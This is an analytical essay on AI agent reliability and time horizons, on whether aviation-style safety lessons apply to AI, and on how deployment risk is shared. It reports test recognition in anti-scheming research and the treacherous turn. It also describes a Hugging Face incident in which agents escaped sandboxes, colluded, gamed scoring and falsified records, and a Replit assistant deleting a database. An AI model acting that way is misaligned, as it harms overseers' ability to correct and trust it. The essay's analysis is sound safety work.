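In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the model's 80% horizon as four hours.

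These numbers are imprecise. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of its upper limit. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using then.

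METR released an update with much longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises press reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It does not give the success rate for the week-long tasks.

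### How long at 99%?

Few businesses would let an agent work alone if it failed half the time, or even a fifth of the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the excitement over Mythos for this reason. He argued that a chart of 50% success does not show whether a model is reliable, and that nobody had data for 95% or 99% success.

We can get a rough idea of the missing numbers with a simple assumption. If a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours were equally likely to fail at every moment, its chance of completing a task of t hours would be

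0.5^(t/16).

This gives 99% for a task of about 14 minutes.

METR's curve has a different shape. If it passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at four hours, the chance of success is

16 / (16 + t).

The table compares the two:

| Chance of success | Task length if failure is equally likely at every moment | Task length on a curve of METR's type |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 4 hours |
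| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute 23 seconds | 58 seconds |

Both columns are illustrations, and nobody has measured the values in the last two rows. Small changes in the curve can also change the results a lot. If the 80% horizon were three hours instead of four, the 99% horizon in the second column would be less than four minutes.

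GPT-5's results suggest that failure is not equally likely at every moment of a task. If it were, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25 minutes. GPT-5 failed some short tasks on every attempt, so shortening tasks raised its success rate less than a constant failure rate would predict.

METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, a model must complete about 300 tasks without a failure to show a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. METR's main set had somewhat more than a hundred tasks, of all lengths. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate.

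### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, calls progress towards high reliability a "march of nines". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. Each further nine, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. He thought Tesla had gained perhaps two or three nines in his five years there.

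This is compatible with the rapid progress in METR's trend. In the last three rows of the table, each extra nine of reliability shortens the task to about a tenth. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in about a year, so a model would gain about one nine a year on a task of fixed length. Starting from 10 minutes in May 2026, the 99% horizon would reach an eight-hour working day in about 20 months, and the 99.9% horizon would take another year.

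Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate the speed of progress. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* describes a prediction Ajeya Cotra made early in 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with about 40 hours near the top of the range she thought likely. A month later, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours.

But the estimate of one nine a year assumes that the pace will last and that it applies at high success rates. Rockets and large programs became reliable quickly at first and then more slowly, as engineers ran out of common faults to fix. METR's tasks may also be easier than ordinary work. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR itself says very few punish mistakes.

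Figures from AI companies' own work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but OpenAI's agents still failed on more than half of them. Naam calculates that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

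Part of the gap between these results and METR's comes from how each group measures human time. METR's professionals don't know the project when they start a task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert who does could be up to ten times faster. A 40-hour task on METR's scale might then take that expert four hours, and OpenAI's agents succeed a little less than half the time on tasks of roughly that length.

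Higher success rates also seem harder to reach in real work than on METR's tasks. On those tasks, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the length of task Mythos could complete to about a quarter. At OpenAI, raising it from 46% to 80% cut the length from about three hours to 16 minutes, less than a tenth. The two sets of data use different methods, so this comparison is rough. But if it is right, each additional nine of reliability will be harder to reach in ordinary work than METR's curve suggests.

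### When somebody checks the work

How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect. Many programmers use AI coding assistants despite the mistakes these tools make, because they can read and test the code before using it. But when an agent acts on its own, its mistakes take effect immediately. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They conclude that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant but not for an agent that works alone.

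An assistant can save time even with a low success rate. Suppose that a job takes a person T minutes, that checking the agent's version takes c minutes, and that the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes the failures, the average time per job is

c + (1 − p)T,

which is less than T whenever p is greater than c/T. For a one-hour job that takes ten minutes to check, the agent saves time if it succeeds more than 17% of the time. If checking takes 45 minutes, it has to succeed more than 75% of the time.

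This assumes that the person catches every error, although people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, an agent that works unchecked must succeed more than 99% of the time to be worth using. An agent with a 99% time horizon of ten minutes, meaning it succeeds 99% of the time on tasks that take a person ten minutes, could handle a short refund request for an airline, but not a day's work on the airline's accounts.

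Many uses fall between these two cases, with people checking only the outputs that look doubtful. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds and gets 100 wrong, and the airline has time to check 200. If the agent reports low confidence on 200 refunds that include 80 of the errors, checking those leaves 20 errors among the other 800, or 2.5%. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 200 checks will find only about 20, and about 10% of the remaining refunds will still be wrong. In the Princeton study, agents on GAIA had become no better at telling their successes from their failures, so their confidence had become no better a guide to which outputs to check.

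Models have improved most on work that is easy to check. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can mark the result, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. This is harder when success is a matter of judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

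There are similar differences within a single job. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

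An employer can learn such differences and assign work accordingly, as the air traffic controllers did with their tools. The hardest cases are tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the agent was right. Checking the choice sooner may take a person almost as much time and expertise as making it without the agent.

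## Is AI enough like earlier machines for their history to apply?

The history of aircraft and boilers applies fairly well to AI products that do one job in known conditions, but much less well to highly capable agents that act on their own. Such an agent may behave differently when someone is testing it, and a single failure could be too large for anyone to learn from.

### The turbojet

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of the comparison with aircraft. NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity* reports that he told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. In another version, quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, the year is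 1920, and LeCun adds that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity.

His argument has four steps:

1. Before a machine exists, nobody can explain in detail how to make it safe.
2. Engineers nevertheless made turbojets safe, through decades of testing and refinement.
3. Their mistakes killed some people but left everyone else able to correct them.
4. Human-level AI will develop in the same way.

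Critics mostly accept the history. They doubt that every mistake with a powerful AI system would leave people able to correct it.

Even with aircraft, people died while the technology was being refined. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of changes to cover every cause they could think of, and the aircraft returned to service in March. About two weeks later another broke up near Naples, killing 21. Engineers then put a whole Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate repeated flights, until it split open from metal fatigue, which none of their changes had addressed. When LeCun made a similar argument in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, the editors added a note that trial and error in aviation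 had killed thousands of passengers.

LeCun's turbojet comparison was about a machine that nobody has built, though people often use it to defend today's chatbots. He told TIME that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are an "off-ramp" from the road to human-level AI. He proposes a different design, with built-in objectives that would prevent the system from producing any output that broke its rules. If he is right, refining current models will not remove their errors, and the safety of future AI depends on replacing those models.

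LeCun's position had changed little by October 2026. He told an event in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to the Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also said AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take control.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, whose effects will depend on how people adopt it. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

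Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separate three stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Then people and organisations gradually adopt the products and change how they work. Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products. A model can improve every few months while hospitals take years to change how they treat patients. This delay gives regulators and users time to find faults.

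Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone let it make important decisions, so one that lacked common sense would fail early. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and say developers can look for it before and after release. For the dangers that remain, they recommend resilience in the essay's outline, meaning society should be able to absorb failures it did not predict.

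The history of driverless cars partly supports the view that people wait for proof of safety before they use a dangerous machine. Uber and Cruise lost permission or funding after serious crashes, while Waymo expanded in stages. But people do not always wait. Steamboat travel grew quickly while boilers were at their worst, and NASA put astronauts on the Shuttle's first orbital flight.

Safety engineers make a more practical claim, that methods from other industries can help make AI safe, though they don't predict that it will become so. Kroll and colleagues use past accidents to this end. The same methods can also lead people to reject a technology, as in Dobbe's argument against general-purpose models.

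Aviation's history can also support caution. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) points out that commercial flying took decades to become as safe as it is now. AI is advancing faster than institutions usually adapt, so the essay concludes that we cannot rely on existing institutions alone to make it safe. The risk of flying halved about once a decade, while the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has recently doubled every few months.

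Whether the comparison holds depends on how AI differs from earlier machines. Two imaginary systems can help test each difference. One is a program that reads mammograms and marks possible tumours for a doctor to examine. The other is a highly capable agent that runs a company's computer network and can install software, change passwords and read everyone's files.

### Models change within months

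An airliner design stays in service for decades, so a lesson from one accident still applies to the rest of the fleet. AI developers replace their best models much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026. If each model counts as a new machine, it starts with no track record.

An AI model can build a track record quickly, though. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million uses without a failure. A fleet of 500 airliners, each making four flights a day, would need about four years to make that many flights. A model that answers a million requests a day would need three days, as long as someone noticed every failure.

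This speed doesn't help with failures that take a long time to appear. Suppose the network agent leaves a security hole that nobody finds for a year. If the company changes the agent's model every six months, it will have replaced the model responsible twice by then. Engineers then have to find out whether the current model makes the same mistake, and the current model's own worst mistakes may still be undiscovered.

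Defenders of the analogy can reply that a new model is rarely entirely new. Developers reuse much of the training data and many of the methods, so the old model's record is still some evidence about the new one, as Salako and colleagues argue for software in general. New versions are also easy to test on old cases. Before a hospital accepts a new version of the mammogram program, it can run it on every image the old version read and compare the results with the patients' later diagnoses. If the new version does worse, the hospital can keep the old one. An aircraft manufacturer can't fly a new airliner through every flight its predecessor made.

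The network agent is harder to test this way. Its actions change what happens next, so engineers can't just replay last year's events and compare the answers. They need a simulated network, which may leave out something important. The company also buys the new model because it can do things the old model could not, and the old record contains no evidence about those things.

### Work without fixed conditions

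Regulators approve an airliner for certain speeds, altitudes and weights. The mammogram program has similar limits, because it receives only one type of image, but a general-purpose model receives whatever its users type. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that developers can train a model on common questions, but users will always ask many rarer ones, and a model that seemed brilliant may answer those with nonsense.

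A formula that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed gives a rough idea of how long this tail is. Suppose that testers sort n requests into kinds, and that s of those kinds appear only once. The chance that the next request is of a kind nobody has seen before is then approximately

s / n.

If a million requests to a general assistant include 50,000 kinds that appear only once, about 5% of new requests will be of an unseen kind. If a million mammograms include only 100 kinds that appear once, the figure is 0.01%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would depend on how finely the testers sort the requests, but they show why the same number of tests can cover almost all of one system's work and leave large gaps in another's. The estimate also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but users keep finding new uses for a general model, and some deliberately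 look for requests that will make it misbehave.

Developers can limit what a system may do even if they can't limit what people ask of it. An agent that can refund at most $200 can't pay out $200,000, however strange the request. Narayanan's distinction between models and products is useful because a regulator can ask whether a refund service is safe with its spending limit, logs and staff, without having to decide whether the underlying model is safe for every possible purpose.

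Such limits suit the refund service better than the network agent. If the network agent needs permission for every change, it saves its owners little work, but if it can make any change, it could cause an accident almost anywhere in the network. Older systems face the same trade-off between safety and efficiency.

### Behaviour that nobody designed

Engineers chose the shape and thickness of every part of the Comet's cabin. When a cabin failed, they could find where it had split and make that part stronger in later aircraft. Developers don't choose most of a neural network's behaviour this way. A computer adjusts billions of numbers in the network until it does well on its training tasks, and its developers often can't explain why it gives a particular answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), therefore describe AI models as grown rather than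 crafted.

This makes it harder to learn from failures. Developers who find a bad answer can train the model to avoid it, but they may not know whether they have removed the cause or only one of its effects. The new training can also change the model's behaviour in other situations.

Still, people have learned to trust things they do not fully understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists are still working out exactly how these drugs make people unconscious. Trials and careful monitoring established which doses were safe for which patients. Waymo's cars learned much of their driving from examples, but their record on city streets is still good evidence of how reliable they are. A machine with learned behaviour can therefore earn trust through its record, at least where its future work resembles its past work.

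Researchers in a field called interpretability are also trying to read the numbers inside models. They can sometimes find a pattern that corresponds to a concept, then strengthen or weaken it and watch how the model's behaviour changes. These methods could eventually expose a hidden weakness in an AI model before it kills anyone else, as the water tank did for the Comet. But so far they explain only parts of what a large model does.

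Users of the mammogram program have less need of such explanations. If it has correctly read hundreds of thousands of images from many hospitals, they have good evidence that it will read the next one from those hospitals correctly, even if nobody knows how it works. The network agent's users want to know how it will act in situations that have never come up. They can't learn this from its record, so they need to understand what causes its good behaviour.

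### A machine that can recognise a test

A metal wing bends in a laboratory as it would in flight, but some machines behave differently in tests. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Investigators discovered this after researchers measured emissions in ordinary driving.

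Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. For OpenAI's o3, the training cut the rate of covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%.

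But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this suspicion, and more common when they weakened it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. In one experimental training run, the share of cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

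That figure is hard to interpret, because a model may recognise a test without writing so, or may write it and behave no differently. Even a correct figure of 20% would not necessarily ruin the tests. Suppose that a bad model misbehaves on 1% of tasks unless it recognises a test, in which case it always behaves well. The table gives its chance of passing 1,000 tests without being caught:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that still work | Chance that the bad model passes them all |
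|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 20.6% | 794 | 0.03% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

If the model recognises a random fifth of the tests, the rest will almost certainly still reveal if it misbehaves. But recognition may not be random. A test that gives the model a chance to steal a company's secrets may look more artificial than a test of routine work. The model could therefore recognise nearly all of the tests that matter most, and running more of them would add almost no information.

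Developers can make tests more realistic by copying real tasks. They can also monitor models in ordinary use, much as investigators caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. And they can read a model's written reasoning or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. Each method has limits. For example, monitoring finds misconduct only as it happens or afterwards, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what matters.

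The mammogram program hardly raises this problem. Testers can give it real mammograms from real patients, so it has nothing to recognise.

### Good behaviour while weak

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, described a more troubling possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), which he called the treacherous turn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system has goals that conflict with what people want.
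2. While it is weak, people can correct it or switch it off if it misbehaves.
3. If it is clever enough to understand this, it can serve its goals better by cooperating.
4. Once it is strong enough that people can't stop it, it no longer has this reason to cooperate.
5. Its good behaviour while weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave when strong.

Bostrom also imagined how people might come to trust such a system. In his scenario, driverless vehicles and robots have accidents over several decades, and smarter versions have fewer. People conclude, with plenty of evidence, that smarter AI is safer. They then apply the lesson to a system smart enough to hide its goals. The example is a warning against using Waymo's record to defend more powerful agents.

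LeCun replies that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He told TIME that orangutans are clever but have no wish to dominate anyone, since they are not a social species. This answers the claim that any intelligent machine will want power for its own sake, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on that claim. An agent that only wanted a high score could still have reason to stop people from interfering with it.

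Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reply: small failures should come first. An AI system is unlikely to become a perfect deceiver overnight, so weaker models would probably try to hide their intentions and get caught first. Developers could study those attempts and change how they train later models. Critics worry that if developers punish only the deceptions they catch, later models may deceive less or may deceive in ways nobody notices, and the test results could look the same in either case.

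A record of good behaviour is evidence of restraint only if the system had a real opportunity to misbehave. A bank clerk who has never had a key to the vault has not shown that she would leave the money alone. The mammogram program has no such opportunity and never will, but the network agent gets more of them whenever its owners give it more work or upgrade it to a more capable model.

### Failures that leave no second chance

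The third step in LeCun's argument is that people can still correct mistakes after they happen. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this for AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence. They argue that developers can study and correct a system while it is too weak to overpower humanity, but that the same methods must work on the first system strong enough to do so, because if they fail, nobody will be left to improve them. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but some faults appear only in space, where nobody can reach it.

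Learning by trial and error, as people did with boilers and airliners, works only if each failure does limited harm. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% chance of a disaster that nobody could recover from, the chance of getting through 20 generations would be

0.99^20 ≈ 82%.

The 1% is only an illustration. But developers could never reduce such a risk by studying the disaster itself, so they would have to learn enough from smaller failures.

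LeCun thinks the history of earlier machines will apply to AI, because AI will improve gradually. Gradual progress helps, but it doesn't guarantee a useful warning before a failure. A bridge can carry slightly heavier lorries each year and still collapse suddenly when one exceeds its limit. Even so, a first attempt can succeed. Many space probes have worked, partly because engineers allowed for faults they could not predict and kept the ability to send new instructions.

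Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on claims that go beyond the analogy. Someone must build a system that powerful, it must have harmful goals, and the available safeguards must fail. No accident record can settle how likely this is, because nothing of the kind has happened. Their argument is a good reason not to infer from the history of the turbojet that AI will be safe, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely.

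### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of how well several models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned down some of the usual safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

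OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

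Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. The agents joined in even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

The agents also expected the scorer to read the records of their work, and looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the records the researchers evaluated contained small falsified passages. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents were trying to fool. These figures are approximate because the researchers had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

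LeCun sees the incident as an ordinary engineering failure. In an interview for Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test models. On this reading, it was a small, early failure that killed nobody and destroyed no company. Investigators could study it in detail, and OpenAI can now build better barriers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour.

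People who fear more capable agents can point to the same facts. The agents worked together against the purpose of the test, and some tried to hide what they had done. Better barriers may stop the next attempt without changing what the agents will try to do. The safeguards on public products did not help, because the incident took place inside a developer's research systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to give society time, but a dangerous agent may be able to do harm before anyone adopts it.

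LeCun is right about the barriers. His claim that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" is much weaker, because OpenAI says their actions conflicted with the goals of their tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that this was as much a failure of alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend, as a failure of security.

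The incident was not a treacherous turn either. The agents did not behave well for months while waiting to become stronger, and investigators could read much of their reasoning. But it had some elements of one, since the agents pursued a score against their instructions and changed their behaviour according to how they expected someone to check it.

Small failures preceded this incident too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. NASA had similar warnings from its damaged O-rings. So the incident supports the claim that warnings will come, but weakens the claim that developers will act on them in time.

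Whether AI will resemble the Comet depends on how developers fix it. Engineers made the Comet safer only after they found the cause of the crashes, and their earlier changes had been guesses. METR wants independent researchers to look for the cause of such misbehaviour in AI, including whether particular training runs encouraged it and whether the planned fixes would remove it. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and the developer may have a new model by then.

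### Where the history applies

The differences between AI and earlier machines matter to very different degrees for the two imaginary systems:

| Difference from earlier machines | Program that reads mammograms | Highly capable agent that runs a network |
|---|---|---|
| Models change within months | Weakens the analogy, but the hospital can test each version on old images or keep the old one | Weakens it more, because new models have new abilities |
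| No fixed operating conditions | Matters only if people use it on other patients or equipment | Weakens it a lot |
| Nobody designed the behaviour | Makes faults harder to trace, but a large record can make up for much of this | Weakens it a lot, because the record doesn't cover new situations |
| It may recognise a test | Hardly matters | Weakens it a lot |
| It may behave well only while weak | Does not apply | Could make a good record worthless |
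| A failure may leave no second chance | Does not apply to humanity, though a patient may die | Matters if the agent becomes powerful enough |

A narrow AI product differs from earlier machines in two serious ways. It is updated often, and nobody can fully explain its behaviour. Both make it harder to build and use a track record, but engineers already know ways to manage them. The makers of the mammogram program can reasonably point to aviation if they also report failures, find their causes and change the design slowly enough that lessons from one version still apply to the next, as the aviation industry did.

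Test recognition, the treacherous turn and the lack of a second chance weaken the analogy only for systems that can understand their situation and act on it with little supervision. Many current agents fall between the two examples. An agent that issues small refunds is closer to the mammogram program, even if the same model could run a network, because its owners have limited what it can do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were closer to the other example, because they could recognise what someone would check and the limits on their actions failed.

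## Who should bear the risk while the evidence is being gathered?

Until the evidence improves, the risk of a new technology should fall, as far as possible, on a small number of people who have chosen to use it and stand to gain from it. A robotaxi company can roughly meet these conditions by starting in one city, but the developer of an AI system that could harm people everywhere can't, so it needs much better evidence before release.

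Some evidence comes only from use, so someone always has to go first. Suppose none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a certain side effect. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that the side effect affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 2,000, a trial of this size has a 22% chance of missing it, and the drug will then harm about 500 of the first million people who take it.

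Letting everyone use a new technology from the start creates a different problem, which *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) takes from David Collingridge's work on the social control of technology. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so many people may depend on it that they can no longer change it easily. Van de Poel therefore favours introducing a technology gradually, watching its effects and adjusting it along the way.

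### The case for starting early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made a strong case for early use in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which compares two policies for driverless cars. Under one, Americans can buy the cars from 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of miles after 40 years. Under the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars reach 80% of miles 30 years later.

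According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), introducing autonomous vehicles early would save 1.1 million lives by 2070, while introducing them late would save 580,000. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Introducing the vehicles early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and waiting did not save more lives in the long term in any of them.

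Part of their argument is that cars learn from driving, so cars with customers improve faster. A simplified calculation can test how much depends on this. Suppose that human drivers alone would kill 40,000 people a year, and that both the driverless share of miles and the safety of the cars rise in a straight line to the levels in the two policies. The number of lives saved each year is then

40,000 × driverless share of miles × reduction in risk.

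Adding up the years to 2070 gives these totals:

| Policy | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Start in 2020, and the cars are 90% safer by 2035 | 840,000 |
| Start in 2020, and the cars are 90% safer only by 2040 | 820,000 |
| Start in 2020, and the cars never become more than 10% safer | 96,000 |
| Wait until 2040, when the cars are 90% safer | 430,000 |

The early start saves about twice as many lives as waiting, as in RAND's model. Slower learning barely changes the total, because most of the benefit comes from the extra years of people riding in safer cars. But this advantage depends on the cars improving somehow. If people kept buying cars that were only 10% safer, the early start would save less than a quarter as many lives as waiting.

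Both policies also assume that the cars are safer than human drivers on the day they go on sale, and Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure this. A mistake about their safety would do much less harm in a small fleet. If the cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 40 extra deaths a year when driving 1% of all miles, but about 3,200 when driving 80%.

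Kalra thought driverless cars should go on sale when they were somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry. RAND discloses that her husband was president of a robotics company, Nuro, and had worked on Google's driverless cars, but says this did not influence the report.

### Does use make a technology safer?

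A technology becomes safer through use only if people notice its failures, find the cause and change the design. Steamboat boilers kept exploding for years after the Franklin Institute had explained why, and a paperless voting machine could miscount for years without anyone noticing.

OpenAI makes an argument about AI similar to RAND's. Its policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a series of gradually better models. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect one sudden leap to AI that could change the world, so it treated early models with more caution than their abilities seemed to require and at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects steady progress and sees learning from each model as the way to make the next one safe. Gradual releases also give society time to adapt.

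OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company exposed failures its tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then restored access. This supports the claim that tests are not enough. But these failures were found through closely monitored use within one company, so they do not show that the public needs to take part at that stage.

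Experience with one model also helps less if the next is very different. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance, told Fortune (2025) that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and changes are minor, and doubted that OpenAI's systems would always change so little. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for later ones.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, rejects the policy for superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. MIRI argues in *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* that if there is a decent chance of human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it. OpenAI's policy works only if people can survive and study every failure along the way. The company accepts that some future models may be too risky for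 general release, and says it might then test them in secure settings or offer them only to trusted users.

### Who agreed to the experiment?

Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed in 2018, had not agreed to take part in a test. Under the rule for deciding when to rely on a system, its chance of working must exceed L / (B + L), where B is the benefit if it works and L is the loss if it fails. This rule assumes that the same person receives the benefit and risks the loss. For a bystander who gains nothing, B is zero, so the system would have to work every time.

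Bystanders benefit if the machine replaces something more dangerous. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, so its cars probably make a typical pedestrian in Phoenix safer. The objection that bystanders never consented is much stronger when a company keeps most of the gain and bystanders become less safe, or when nobody yet knows whether they do.

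Medical researchers handle this by asking each patient for informed consent. Van de Poel explains why this often fails for technology. Nobody can identify everyone a chemical plant or power station might harm. Even if they could, requiring everyone's consent would let one person block a project that helped millions. And the information people need to make an informed choice may not exist yet.

He therefore went back to the principles behind consent. He compared three codes for experiments on people, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted their rules into 16 conditions for introducing a new technology. In shortened form, they are:

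1. People have first used all other reasonable ways to learn about the risks and benefits.
2. Somebody monitors the effects, with respect for privacy.
3. The people in charge are able and willing to change or stop the experiment.
4. They contain the risks as far as they reasonably can.
5. They expand it deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more.
6. They keep it flexible, so that society does not become locked in to the technology.
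7. It does not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises.
8. It is reasonable to expect some benefit to society.
9. Everyone's responsibilities are clear.
10. The people whom the experiment affects know about it.
11. Democratically legitimate bodies have approved it.
12. The people it affects can influence how it runs.
13. They can withdraw.
14. Vulnerable people stay out of it, or receive extra protection or particular benefits.
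15. The dangers and benefits fall fairly on different groups.
16. Any harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims receive compensation.

Van de Poel's conditions do not require the benefits to outweigh the risks, because comparing the two takes knowledge that people lack about a new technology. He treats each condition as an obligation that people should meet unless they have a stronger moral reason not to.

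The conditions separate a drug trial, a robotaxi pilot and the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These six show the largest differences:

| Condition | Drug trial | Robotaxi pilot | Frontier model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tests first (1) | Laboratory and animal studies | Simulations, then drives with a specialist at the wheel | The developer's own tests, which the model may recognise |
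| Ability to stop (3) | Doctors stop giving the drug | The company takes its cars off the road | The developer can close its own service, but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded |
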